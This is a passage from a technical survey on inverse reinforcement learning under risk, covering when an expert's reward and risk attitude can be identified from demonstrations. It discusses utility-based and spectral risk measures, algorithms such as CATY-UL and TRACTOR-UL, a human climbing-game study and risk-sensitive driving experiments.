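Such behaviour also constrains the reward. In this model, the past affects the expert's choices only through the total reward earned so far. If the expert strictly prefers different actions after two histories, those histories must have different totals. An observer can therefore discard every candidate reward that gives them the same total.

The absence of such behaviour shows much less. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step. A risk-neutral expert who gets a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other would do the same. So an observer who sees such a policy in only one environment cannot rule out risk neutrality.

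To compute what an expert with a curved $U$ would do, one can plan in Bäuerle and Rieder's enlarged state space, which includes the reward so far, $y$. Working backwards from the last step, the best achievable expected utility is

$$V_H(s,y) = \max_a U\big(y + r(s,a)\big), \qquad V_t(s,y) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}\big(s',\, y + r(s,a)\big)\right].$$

The difficulty is that $y$ can take many values. With 4 states and 3 actions, there may be $12^4 = 20{,}736$ by the fifth step. Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of a small number $\epsilon_0$, so the number of possible values grows only in proportion to $H/\epsilon_0$. They also point out that enlarging the state is not a simple fix when the reward is unknown, because the observer cannot compute $y$ and would have to put the whole history of states and actions into the state.

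Exponential utility is the exception. Since

$$e^{-\beta(y+z)} = e^{-\beta y}\, e^{-\beta z},$$

past reward $y$ multiplies the relevant expectation for every action by the same factor and cannot affect their order. With $\beta=0.01$, the gamble on 150 euros is worth 37 euros to someone with nothing and 37 euros to someone with 1,000, so both take the safe 50. With discounting, the effective $\beta$ shrinks at each step, so the expert's choice can depend on the time but still not on past reward. Marthe and colleagues describe the exponential form as the only non-linear transformation of the return that allows planning without the running total. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) attributes the proof of uniqueness among utility-based criteria to earlier work by Marthe and co-authors.

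An observer in a single environment therefore cannot tell an exponential expert from a risk-neutral expert with other rewards. Even when the reward is known, observing one policy narrows $\beta$ only to a range. In the example, choosing the safe 50 shows only that $\beta$ is at least 0.0039. Marthe and colleagues prove that in any finite problem, a finite set of policies includes an optimal one for every value of $\beta$, and that each of these policies is optimal on a finite collection of intervals. They developed the result for planning, but it also describes the feasible set for $\beta$. The larger the best action's advantage over the others, the further $\beta$ can move before the policy changes.

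### What one environment reveals when the reward is known

In utility learning, where the observer knows the reward, Lazzati and Metelli fix the scale by setting $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, with each reward between 0 and 1. A strictly increasing, continuous $U$ with this scale is in the feasible set exactly when it makes the expert's action the best one at every combination of state, step and past reward that the expert reaches.

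They then ask whether any function in this set is good enough in practice, and prove by example that it may not be. In their first example, the expert chooses between two actions:

- Action 1 gives a return of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability.
- Action 2 gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability.

The expert takes action 1, which implies only that $U(1) \geq U(0.25)+U(0.75)$. For example, two utility functions that satisfy this condition both have $U(0.25)=0.01$ and $U(1)=1.99$, but $U(0.75)$ is 0.02 in the first and 0.99 in the second. If the dynamics change so that action 2 gives a return of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 0.597 under both functions. The expected utility of action 1 is 0.505 under the first function and 0.748 under the second, so the expert would choose action 2 under the first and action 1 under the second (their Proposition 4.1).

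Proposition 4.2 shows the same failure when the rewards change but the dynamics do not. The two functions agree at returns of 0.5 and 1.5, where they give 0.1 and 1.5. At a return of 1, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.8. Both are consistent with the expert preferring an even chance of 0 or 1 to a lottery that pays 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1.5 with probability 0.1. With the new rewards, the expert must choose between an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5, worth 0.80 under both functions, and a 90% chance of 1. The 90% chance is worth 0.81 under the first function and 0.72 under the second, so a small error in $U$ is enough to reverse the predicted choice.

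Imitation can fail even when the imitator faces the same options as the expert. In the example for Proposition 4.3, the expert chooses among a certain 0.5, a 9% chance of 1, and nothing, and takes the certain 0.5. This choice fits a utility function with $U(0.5)=0.1$ and $U(1)=1.11$, under which the 9% chance is just as good. It also fits one with $U(0.5)=1.099$ and $U(1)=1.1$, under which the 9% chance is worth only 0.099. An imitator who optimises the first function may take the 9% chance. If the second function is the expert's true one, this loses one unit of utility on a scale from 0 to 2.

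Proposition 4.4 concerns an observer who wants to judge how much the expert would value some other policy. If the expert can have a return of 0, 1 or 2 for certain and takes 2, the choice does not determine $U(1)$, which could be 0.1 or 1.1. Two candidate utility functions can therefore assign values that differ by 1 to a policy that returns 1.

These examples show that the risk attitude can remain too uncertain to use even when the reward and the expert's complete policy in one environment are known exactly. Because the examples are constructed, they do not indicate how often such failures occur. Demonstrations from several environments shrink the set of possible $U$, because $U$ must then explain all of them.

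### Learning the utility function from limited data

So far the observer knew the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly. Lazzati and Metelli also give two algorithms for an observer who has to estimate both. The observer has recorded trajectories of the expert from $N$ environments and can sample the next state for any state, action and step. Both algorithms rely on a measure of how badly a candidate $U$ fits one environment:

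$$C(U) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}[U(G)].$$

This is the expected utility the expert would give up if $U$ were the true utility function. It is zero exactly when $U$ is in the feasible set. Requiring exactly zero is too strict when the quantities are estimated, so the observer accepts candidates whose total misfit across all environments is at most a threshold $\Delta$.

The first algorithm, CATY-UL, decides whether to accept a candidate utility $U$. It samples every state, action and step equally often to estimate the dynamics. It uses the demonstrations to estimate how often the expert achieves each return, and averages $U$ over those returns. It then plans in the enlarged state space to find the highest expected utility any policy could achieve, and subtracts the expert's average from it. With high probability, the algorithm accepts every candidate whose total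 misfit is below $\Delta-\epsilon$ and rejects every candidate whose total misfit is above $\Delta+\epsilon$. It gives no guarantee for candidates in between.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and utility functions with slope at most $L$, the following amounts of data per environment are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Samples of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
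| Test one candidate | $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ | $N^2SAH^4/\epsilon^2$ |
| Test a whole class of candidates | $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$ | $N^2S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

The number of expert trajectories required does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the algorithm needs only the expert's distribution of returns, not the full policy. Halving the error tolerance $\epsilon$ requires four times as many trajectories to test one candidate but sixteen times as many to test a whole class.

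The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a single function that fits. It starts from any increasing $U$ and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the current $U$ in each environment.
2. Simulate that policy to find how often it achieves each return.
3. Lower $U$ at returns that this policy achieves more often than the expert, and raise it at returns that the expert achieves more often.
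4. Replace the result by the nearest increasing function whose slope stays below $L$.

The third operation is a step of gradient descent on the misfit, and the output is the average of the functions produced along the way. For a fixed policy, the misfit is linear in $U$, with a slope proportional to the difference between the two distributions of returns. The misfit is the maximum of these linear expressions, so it is convex and gradient descent does not get stuck in a local minimum. With as many samples as CATY-UL needs for a whole class, about $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$ repetitions bring the total misfit below $\epsilon$ with high probability. The proof assumes that the fourth operation is exact, but in practice a numerical solver approximates it.

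A utility function in the feasible set may not be the expert's. When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on one human participant's answers, the starting function affected where the result ended up but had little influence on its shape. They also found that very large steps worked best with a single environment, which they attribute to the large number of functions that fit. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, adding environments increased the number of repetitions needed, while adding states and actions did not.

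### Fifteen people and a climbing game

The human data come from a survey of 15 members of the laboratory. Lazzati and Metelli described a game with four levels and five moves, in which the player starts at the second level. At every move the player can stay and collect the level's normal pay, try to climb for no pay, or collect double pay at the risk of falling. An attempt to climb succeeds one time in three, and taking double pay leads to a fall one time in five. The player can't climb from the top level or fall from the bottom one.

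| Action | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 euros | 30 euros | 100 euros | 500 euros |
| Try to climb | 0 euros | 0 euros | 0 euros | 0 euros |
| Take double pay | 0 euros | 60 euros | 200 euros | 1,000 euros |

Participants knew all the probabilities and payments. They said what they would do in 33 combinations of level, move and money already earned. Ten of the 15 participants chose differently at the same level and move depending on how much they had already earned.

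Neither a risk-neutral player nor one with exponential utility would have a reason to do this, so the result favours the model over most earlier ones. The evidence is limited, though, because participants answered hypothetical questions that stated their past earnings, which may have encouraged them to take the money into account. The count also includes any dependence on earnings, consistent or not, so it does not show that one utility function explains each person's answers.

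Lazzati and Metelli tested this second point with CATY-UL. For several utility functions, they calculated the share of the best achievable expected utility that each participant's policy would lose. The average loss was 13% with a square-root function, 28% with a linear one and 45% with a square one. They conclude that the risk-averse square-root function describes the participants better than the risk-neutral linear one.

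The measure gives smaller losses under concave functions even when no risk is involved, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A policy that earns half of the best possible return with certainty has a loss of 50% under a linear function, 29% under a square root and 75% under a square. Some of the difference between the averages could come from this effect.

Each participant also answered one-off questions, such as what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a certain 10, 30 or 2,000 euros. The utility functions from these answers gave an average loss of 22% in the game, worse than using the same square root for everyone. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot carry their one-off preferences over to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. The first explanation, if right, is a problem for measuring $U$ with simple lotteries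 and then using it to infer a reward from longer behaviour. For two participants, all four functions gave losses of 1% or less, so we can learn almost nothing about their attitude to risk from their answers.

### Learning both at once

Lazzati and Metelli left the problem of learning $r$ and $U$ together to future work, and it still appears to be open for this model. Their algorithms do not extend directly to this problem because both need the expert's distribution of returns, which the observer cannot calculate from trajectories without knowing the reward.

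Later work has mostly avoided the problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train an agent to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns, so that it copies the expert's risk attitude without representing it as a utility function. Earlier methods matched only the average and CVaR at one level, using policies that ignore past reward. The new method records how often the expert takes each action for every combination of state, step and reward so far, and copies those frequencies. If the frequencies are exact, the agent's distribution of returns matches the expert's exactly, even if the expert's policy depends on the past in a more complicated way. By contrast, in one three-step problem, every policy that ignores past reward has a distribution of returns at least 0.5 away from the expert's, measured as the smallest average change in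 returns that would turn one distribution into the other.

Most of that work assumes a known reward. For an unknown reward, Lazzati and Metelli ask the agent to match the expert's distribution of returns under every possible reward, given known dynamics. The agent can then imitate the expert without anyone deciding which reward and utility function are true. But this works only in the environment where the expert acted. For the driver who stays six car lengths behind, it would reproduce that distance behind the same erratic car. It would not show whether to drive closer behind a steadier car, because that depends on which reward and utility function explain the driver's behavior.

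Wu and colleagues learn a distribution of rewards under a fixed risk measure and likewise leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work. They do not claim to recover a unique reward. In their experiments, the choice of risk measure made little difference as long as it was not too far from the expert's own. This is convenient for imitation, but it means an observer could not determine the expert's risk attitude precisely by trying several risk measures and keeping the one that gives the best imitation.

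## Is risk attitude easier to identify when it distorts probabilities instead of rewards?

If an expert maximizes expected utility, an observer can move curvature between the reward and the utility function without changing any prediction about one-off choices. An expert who uses a risk measure instead changes the weights on different cases and leaves their costs unchanged. To make up for a wrong cost, the observer would have to change those weights, which also apply to every other choice the expert makes. The costs and the risk attitude can therefore be identified together even from one-off choices.

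### What the axioms leave free

The four axioms of a coherent risk measure follow from its worst-case formula, $\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_q[Z]$. If one cost never exceeds another, its average is no higher under any distribution in the risk envelope $\mathcal P$, so its risk is no higher either. Adding 5 to a cost adds 5 to every average and so to the risk, and doubling the cost doubles them all. The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, because the combined cost is averaged under one distribution, while each separate risk can use its own worst distribution. Suppose the expert thinks that a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Losing 1 on heads then has a risk of 0.7, and so does losing 1 on tails, but holding both bets has a risk of only 1 because exactly one of them loses.

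Two of the axioms determine what an observer cannot learn about the costs. Translation invariance (adding a constant) and positive homogeneity (rescaling) together give

$$\rho(aC+b) = a\,\rho(C)+b \qquad \text{for } a>0,$$

so changing the unit and zero point of the costs never changes which option has the lowest risk. The observer can therefore set the lowest cost to 0 and the highest to 1. This convention does not affect the risk attitude, because the level $\kappa$ of a CVaR is a fraction of cases and has no unit. By contrast, the exponential utility function has a coefficient $\beta$ that must change whenever the unit of reward does.

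A general risk envelope is still too flexible to learn from experiments that vary the probabilities. Singh and colleagues write each distribution in the envelope as the true probabilities multiplied by a set of factors, one for each outcome. The axioms do not determine how the permitted factors should change when the probabilities do, so learning how an expert treats a coin flip does not show how the same expert would treat a die roll. To carry a risk attitude from one environment to another, the observer needs a risk measure that depends only on the probability distribution of the cost.

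### Spectral risk measures

Spectral risk measures have this property. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, built them by mixing CVaR at different levels, and showed that every such mixture is a weighted average of the possible costs, ordered from best to worst:

$$\rho(Z)=\int_0^1 \sigma(u)\,F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile function, the cost that a fraction $u$ of cases do not exceed, and $\sigma$ is a weighting called the spectrum. The spectrum of CVaR at level $\kappa$ is $1/\kappa$ on the worst fraction $\kappa$ of cases and zero elsewhere.

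In the driving example, the expert who gives equal weight to the plain average and CVaR at level 0.2 puts a weight of 0.05 on each of the eight harmless outcomes and 0.3 on each of the two bad ones. The risk is 30, as before.

Acerbi proved that a weighted average of this kind is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never decrease as the cases get worse. Value at risk, a common measure in banking, breaks this rule because it puts all the weight on a single quantile and none on the cases worse than it. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 1. The 95% quantile of the loss is 0 for each loan but 1 for the pair, since the chance of at least one loss is 7.84%. The pair's value at risk is therefore greater than the sum of the two loans' values at risk, which coherence rules out.

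Each spectrum gives a different risk measure, so the observer has to find one function. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) describes spectral measures as the coherent measures that are also comonotonically additive, which means that the risk of the sum of two costs equals the sum of their risks whenever the costs rise and fall together.

It is convenient to describe the same expert by the total weight on the worst fraction $p$ of cases:

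$$w(p)=\int_{1-p}^{1}\sigma(u)\,du.$$

This weighting function rises from $w(0)=0$ to $w(1)=1$ and is concave. If an option costs $z$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, its risk is $z\,w(p)$. For CVaR, $w(p)=\min(p,\kappa)/\kappa$.

### Three outcomes are enough

Suppose a parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. The costs to the sender are 0, $c$ and 1, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The sender chooses between two couriers:

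- Courier one delivers late with probability $p$ and otherwise on time.
- Courier two loses the parcel with probability $q$ and otherwise delivers on time.

If the sender minimises CVaR at level $\kappa$, the risks are $c\min(p,\kappa)/\kappa$ and $\min(q,\kappa)/\kappa$. The sender therefore prefers courier one when

$$c\,\min(p,\kappa) < \min(q,\kappa).$$

For each $p$ there is a threshold value of $q$ at which the sender is indifferent. Since $c$ is below 1, the threshold is

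$$q^*(p)=c\,\min(p,\kappa).$$

When $p$ is at most $\kappa$, the ratio $q^*/p$ equals $c$. When $p=1$, the threshold is $c\kappa$, and dividing it by $c$ gives $\kappa$. Two points of indifference therefore suffice to identify both the cost and the risk attitude.

The observer does not know in advance which values of $p$ are small enough for the first step, but can check by halving $p$ and seeing whether the threshold also halves, which happens only if the original $p$ was at most $\kappa$.

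The table compares a sender with $c=0.4$ and $\kappa=0.2$ to two expected-utility senders. For an expected-utility sender, let a lost parcel have disutility 1 and a late parcel have disutility $u$. The expected disutility is then $pu$ with courier one and $q$ with courier two, so the threshold is $pu$.

| Chance of late delivery, $p$ | CVaR sender | Expected utility, $u=0.4$ | Expected utility, $u=0.08$ |
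|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The ratio $q^*/p$ is constant in each expected-utility column. It falls from 0.4 to 0.08 for the CVaR sender, so no single $u$ fits that column. This departure from expected utility identifies the distortion of probabilities. If the ratio were constant, an observer who assumed a spectral risk measure with a bounded spectrum would conclude that the sender was risk-neutral, even if $u$ came from a strongly curved utility function.

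The example needs at least three outcomes. If a parcel could only arrive on time or get lost, every sender would choose the courier with the lower chance of losing it, whatever the values of $\kappa$ and the costs. The middle outcome gives the sender a reason to accept a larger chance of a smaller loss.

### Separating any two experts

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, by Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, extends this from CVaR to spectral risk measures in general. Its Theorem 3.2 concerns an expert who acts once, with an unknown cost $C$ for each outcome and an unknown spectrum. It makes three assumptions:

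- There are at least three outcomes and two actions.
- No two outcomes have the same cost, the lowest cost is 0 and the highest is 1.
- The spectrum is bounded, so no case has an unlimited weight relative to its probability.

Under these assumptions, for any two different pairs of cost and spectrum there is an environment in which no action is optimal for both. An observer who can choose the probabilities freely can therefore always find an environment where the agent's action rules out one of the two pairs. Cheng and colleagues state the result for a finite list of candidates, but it applies to any two pairs that meet the conditions, so no two such pairs can produce the same behaviour in every environment.

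If the two experts rank the outcomes differently, the observer can offer a choice between two certain outcomes. Otherwise the proof uses the best outcome, the worst one and one in between, as in the parcel example. The threshold $g(p)$ now satisfies

$$w(g(p)) = c\,w(p).$$

Applying $g$ repeatedly from $p=1$ gives ever smaller probabilities, and each step multiplies the weight by $c$. For the sender with $c=0.4$ and $\kappa=0.2$, the first four probabilities are 1, 0.08, 0.032 and 0.0128, and their weights are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. Cheng and colleagues show that if two different experts had the same threshold at every $p$, at least one of them would need an unbounded spectrum.

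The same sequence can be used to calculate the answer directly. When the spectrum is bounded, $w$ is nearly a straight line close to zero, so

$$c=\lim_{p\to0}\frac{g(p)}{p},\qquad w(p)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{g^n(p)}{g^n(1)},$$

where $g^n$ means applying $g$ $n$ times. For the sender above, starting from $p=0.1$ gives 0.04 and then 0.016, which is half of 0.032, and $w(0.1)$ is indeed 0.5. The formulas also show a practical difficulty. Unless the observer knows that the expert uses CVaR or some other simple family, the exact answer depends on choices involving extremely rare events.

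### Why the bounded spectrum matters

A sender with $w(p)=\sqrt p$ gives a 1% chance of losing the parcel a weight of 10%. This sender's spectrum grows without limit towards the worst case. With $c=0.4$, the threshold satisfies $\sqrt q = 0.4\sqrt p$, so $q=0.16\,p$. An expected-utility sender with $u=0.16$ has the same threshold at every $p$, so no choice between the two couriers can distinguish the two senders.

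There is a case for ruling out such spectra. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites Shapiro's result that a risk measure with the standard properties has a bounded spectrum if it is finite for every non-negative cost with a finite average. A sender with an unbounded spectrum would therefore assign infinite risk to some costs with a finite average. But this matters little when there are only three outcomes, and Cheng and colleagues leave the unbounded case to future work.

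A richer set of options can separate the two senders without this assumption. Suppose a third courier loses the parcel with probability 0.25 and otherwise delivers it late. For the square-root sender this has a risk of

$$0.4 + 0.6\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.7,$$

the same as a 49% chance of losing the parcel and a 51% chance of delivery on time. The expected-utility sender gives it a disutility of $0.25+0.75\times0.16=0.37$, the same as a 37% chance of losing the parcel. An offer between these two figures, such as a 43% chance, makes them choose differently.

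To see why this works in general, let $s$ be the chance that anything goes wrong and $t$ the chance that the parcel gets lost. The risk of an option is then

$$c\,w(s)+(1-c)\,w(t).$$

The observer can ask how much $s$ may rise in return for a given fall in $t$. The observer can repeat this with the same fall in $t$ to find successive increases in $s$ that matter equally, and these trace out $w$. Any one of these exchanges then gives $c$. This identifies both $w$ and $c$ if $w$ is continuous and strictly increasing, whether or not the spectrum is bounded.

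### The same result in economics

Economists describe this kind of expert with rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin introduced in 1982. The expert ranks the outcomes, gives each one a weight based on both its rank and its probability, and averages the utilities with those weights. Yaari's dual theory of 1987 is the special case in which the utility of money is linear, so all of the risk attitude is in the weights. Expected utility is the special case in which the weights equal the probabilities.

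*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) derives both special cases from an independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse the preference between them. In expected utility, mixing means tossing a coin to decide which lottery to play. In the dual theory, it means averaging the outcomes of the two lotteries rank by rank, the worst with the worst and the best with the best. A person can satisfy one version of the axiom and violate the other, so an observer can test the two separately.

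*Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) notes that the utility function in the rank-dependent model is unique up to its unit and zero point. The weighting function has no free unit because it must run from 0 to 1. In the parcel example, the cost of each outcome takes the place of utility, so by the theorem, choices between lotteries identify the costs and the weights separately. Wakker's method of comparing utility differences relies on the same structure, holding the weights fixed while the outcomes change.

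The theorem assumes that the observer can see choices between all lotteries over the outcomes. Environments with a few fixed probabilities supply only some of these choices. An observer who sees the sender choose only at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.2$ would never learn that $\kappa$ is 0.2, because every $\kappa$ from 0.2 to 1 gives the same two thresholds.

### Several steps and an unknown discount factor

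Theorem 3.3 of Cheng and colleagues extends the result to an expert who acts indefinitely and discounts future costs by an unknown factor $\gamma$. The cost depends only on the state, and the expert applies the risk measure again at every step:

$$V(x)=C(x)+\gamma\min_a\rho\big(V(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the random next state after action $a$. With the same assumptions as before, any two different combinations of cost, spectrum and discount factor have different optimal policies in some environment.

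If the costs or spectra differ, the observer can make the next state depend only on the action and not on the present state. The expert then faces the same one-off choice at every step, and Theorem 3.2 applies. If only the discount factors differ, the observer needs a choice between an earlier cost and a later one. Suppose an expert is in the worst state, with cost 1, and has two ways out:

- One action leads for certain to the middle state, with cost 0.4, and then to the free state for good.
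- The other leads straight to the free state with probability 65.5%, but otherwise leaves the expert in the worst state, facing the same choice again.

A risk-neutral expert with $\gamma=0.3$ gambles, while one with $\gamma=0.5$ takes the certain route, because the possible cost of escaping later matters more to the second expert. The environment that Cheng and colleagues construct for this step does not separate these two experts. There, an expert in the middle state can risk staying or pass through the worst state once, and risking staying is always better if the middle cost and the discount factor sum to less than 1. The theorem still holds because the environment above can be adjusted to separate any two discount factors.

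The assumption that the expert applies the risk measure at every step matters. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs only if two fair coins both land heads. An expert who applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the final loss gives it a risk of 0.5, since half of the worst 50% of cases involve a loss. An expert who applies it after each toss gives it a risk of 1, because the worst half of cases before the first toss is a first head, and the worst half after that is a second head, which brings the loss. An observer who is wrong about when the expert applies the measure would misjudge $\kappa$.

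The best action in this model depends only on the current state, so the model does not fit people who change their choices according to past earnings, as most participants in the climbing game did.

### When the costs are already known

If outcomes are sums of money and the observer assumes that the expert's costs equal the amounts lost, the observer can find the whole weighting function $w$ with one series of questions. The observer asks the expert to choose between losing $c$ for certain and losing 1 with probability $q$, and adjusts $q$ until the expert is indifferent. At that point $w(q)=c$, and the observer repeats this for different values of $c$.

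*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) proves a more general result for known costs. It covers distortion riskmetrics, a class of risk attitudes whose weighting functions need not be concave or even increasing. The class includes value at risk and measures of how widely the costs are spread. Any two experts in this class rank some pair of lotteries in opposite ways, unless one expert's weighting function is a non-negative multiple of the other's. The exception is needed because doubling a weighting function doubles every risk and leaves the ranking unchanged.

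The proof starts from a pattern of changes across the quantiles that one expert would consider an improvement and the other a deterioration. The pattern may not be a lottery itself, because a lottery's quantiles have to increase, but adding a steep enough straight line turns it into one. The line alone is a second lottery. The two lotteries differ by exactly the original pattern, so the experts disagree about which is better. For a finite list of weighting functions, no two of them proportional, a finite set of such comparisons is therefore enough to identify the right one.

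Liu and colleagues contrast their method with that of Cheng and colleagues, which learns more components of the expert's preferences within a narrower class of risk measures. Liu and colleagues' method can handle the broader class because it assumes the costs are known, which is a strong assumption even when the outcomes are money. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain loss of 40 euros and a 16% chance of losing 100. This could mean that the cost is proportional to the money and $w(0.16)=0.4$, or that the person maximises expected utility and finds losing 40 euros 16% as bad as losing 100. An observer who assumes proportional costs would attribute the indifference entirely to the weights, even if the second explanation were true. Questions with three possible losses, like the one with the third courier, can reveal the mistake.

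### Curvature inside the cost

Separating costs from probability weights still leaves reward confounded with utility. Suppose the expert weights probabilities and also applies a utility function $U$ to an underlying reward $r$. Choices then identify the weights and the composite $U\circ r$, but the observer can still split the composite into $U$ and $r$ in any way that makes $r$ rank outcomes in the same order as the composite.

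For example, suppose the three outcomes are losses of 0, 50 and 100 euros, and the observer finds $c=0.4$ and $\kappa=0.2$. The second 50 euros may matter more to the expert than the first. Alternatively, each euro may matter equally, and the expert may be risk-averse through a curved utility as well as through the weights. Both explanations predict the same choices between all lotteries over these losses, so the observer can tell that the expert concentrates on the worst fifth of cases, but not whether this accounts for all of the expert's risk aversion.

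Assuming a coherent risk measure removes the ambiguity by definition, because it makes $U$ linear. This means treating everything in the composite as "cost" and everything in the weights as "risk attitude". Whether this division is right depends on what the observer wants to do with the cost. The composite is enough to predict further choices between lotteries over the same outcomes.

Adding up costs over time does not help in the model of Theorem 3.3, because a separate utility for each step would become part of $C$.

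### When the reward itself is random

So far each outcome has had a fixed cost. Wu and colleagues instead learn a distribution of rewards under a fixed risk measure. Their method alternates between adjusting the reward distribution so that the learner's returns are no better than the expert's at any quantile, and adjusting the learner's policy to do well under the risk measure.

In one test, an agent on a five-by-five grid can reach two goals, one with a reliable reward and one with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A risk-averse expert went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and assigned a high variance to the unreliable one. A Bayesian method that matches only average returns did not detect this variance.

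The demonstrations contain states and actions but no rewards, so the variance has to come from the expert's choices together with the assumptions of the method. A calculation for normal distributions shows how much the assumptions contribute. If a return has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average over its worst fraction $\kappa$ is

$$\mu-k_\kappa\,s,$$

where $k_\kappa$ is about 2.06 at level 0.05 and 1.40 at level 0.2. A goal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is therefore worth −1.06 to an expert at level 0.05. It is worth the same to an expert at level 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1.47, and to a risk-neutral expert if the reward is always −1.06. A choice between goals cannot distinguish these explanations.

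Longer routes separate the mean from the spread to some extent, but not the spread from the risk attitude. If the rewards along a route are independent and normal, and the dynamics are deterministic, the value of the route is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\mu_t-k_\kappa\sqrt{\sum_t\gamma^{2t}s_t^2}.$$

Doubling every standard deviation and halving $k_\kappa$ leaves the value of every route unchanged. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore cannot separate the reward distribution from the risk attitude in this case. If the risk measure applies separately at each step, each reward contributes only $\mu_t-k_\kappa s_t$, so the mean and the spread cannot be separated either. Known randomness in the dynamics could help, because its probabilities do not change when the observer assumes a different spread of rewards.

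In the simulated robot experiments, Wu and colleagues trained the experts with CVaR and by default gave the method CVaR too, so these experiments do not test identification. The results also do not clearly single out one level of CVaR. On one task, the average return was 3,540 at level 0.05 and 3,384 (standard deviation about 150) at level 0.5. A strongly risk-seeking measure, however, gave only 445.

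The most informative evidence comes from a mouse dataset that records dopamine in the brain as well as behaviour. Wu and colleagues applied the method to 159 sequences of spontaneous movements, such as grooming and sniffing, from this dataset. Average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and a skewed reward distribution matched the shape of the dopamine signal better than the Bayesian alternative did. They chose the skewed family because earlier research had found skewed dopamine signals, so some of the match in shape may come from that choice. If dopamine measured reward on a known scale, its spread would fix the standard deviations in the formula above, and the animals' choices could then reveal $\kappa$.

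## What happened when both were estimated from human drivers?

The identification theorems for risk measures assume that the observer can choose the probabilities the expert faces. The fullest early attempt to estimate people's costs and risk measures together used driving games in which the probabilities never changed. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and Singh and colleagues extended it to longer planning and a more realistic simulator. In their model, the expert minimises a coherent risk measure whose risk envelope the observer doesn't know. The expert knows what the car in front might do but not how likely each manoeuvre is. The observer learns from the variety of situations, because the cost of the same manoeuvre depends on where the cars are.

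### How an action narrows the risk envelope

Suppose first that the observer knows the costs. The leading car either brakes or does not, and the driver chooses a gap $u$ between 0 (very close) and 1 (far behind). The cost is $u^2$ if the leader keeps going, because the driver falls behind, and $(1-u)^2$ if it brakes. If the leader brakes with probability $q$, the average cost is

$$(1-q)\,u^2 + q\,(1-u)^2 = u^2 + q\,(1-2u),$$

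which is lowest at $u=q$. A driver who considers any $q$ between 0.1 and 0.4 possible plans for the worst of them. For gaps below 0.5 the worst is 0.4, so the driver chooses a gap of 0.4.

An observer can work backwards from this gap. If the gap is optimal, the average cost under some worst-case distribution must be flat there, so a slightly larger or smaller gap would not lower it. Here that distribution has $q=0.4$, and the average cost is 0.24. No distribution in the risk envelope can give this gap a higher average cost, so $0.16+0.2q \leq 0.24$, which rules out every $q$ above 0.4.

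With more outcomes, each action gives an inequality of the same form,

$$\sum_j q_j\, g_j(x,u) \leq \tau',$$

where $g_j(x,u)$ is the cost of action $u$ in situation $x$ under outcome $j$. A linear program finds the bound $\tau'$. The observer starts with every possible distribution, and each inequality cuts off those on one side of a plane. What remains always contains the true envelope if the expert acts optimally. But the observer cannot undo a cut. Majumdar and colleagues note that if a driver is cautious at first and relaxes later, the method will still conclude that the driver is risk-averse.

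The observer can't learn anything about the lower end of the driver's range from the gap of 0.4. That requires a situation in which the driver is better off if the leader brakes. Suppose the driver's cost rises by 1 whenever the leader keeps going. The average cost is then $u^2+1-2uq$, so the worst case is the lowest $q$ in the range, and the driver chooses a gap of 0.1. The observer can then rule out every $q$ below 0.1.

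Theorem 3 of Singh and colleagues gives conditions under which the predicted action comes to match the expert's everywhere in a region of situations. The observer must see optimal actions in infinitely many situations that come arbitrarily close to every situation in the region. The cost of each outcome must be strictly convex in the action, must vary continuously with the situation, and must not stay low for arbitrarily extreme actions. The theorem does not guarantee that the estimated envelope converges to the true one. If braking is the worse outcome throughout the region, the observer will predict every gap correctly but never learn that the driver's range stops at 0.1.

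In a simulation with three outcomes and known costs, about 20 demonstrations were enough to recover the envelope closely. Many demonstrations add nothing because they rule out only distributions that earlier ones have already ruled out. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore let the robot choose its manoeuvres to be informative.

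### Splitting the costs from the probabilities

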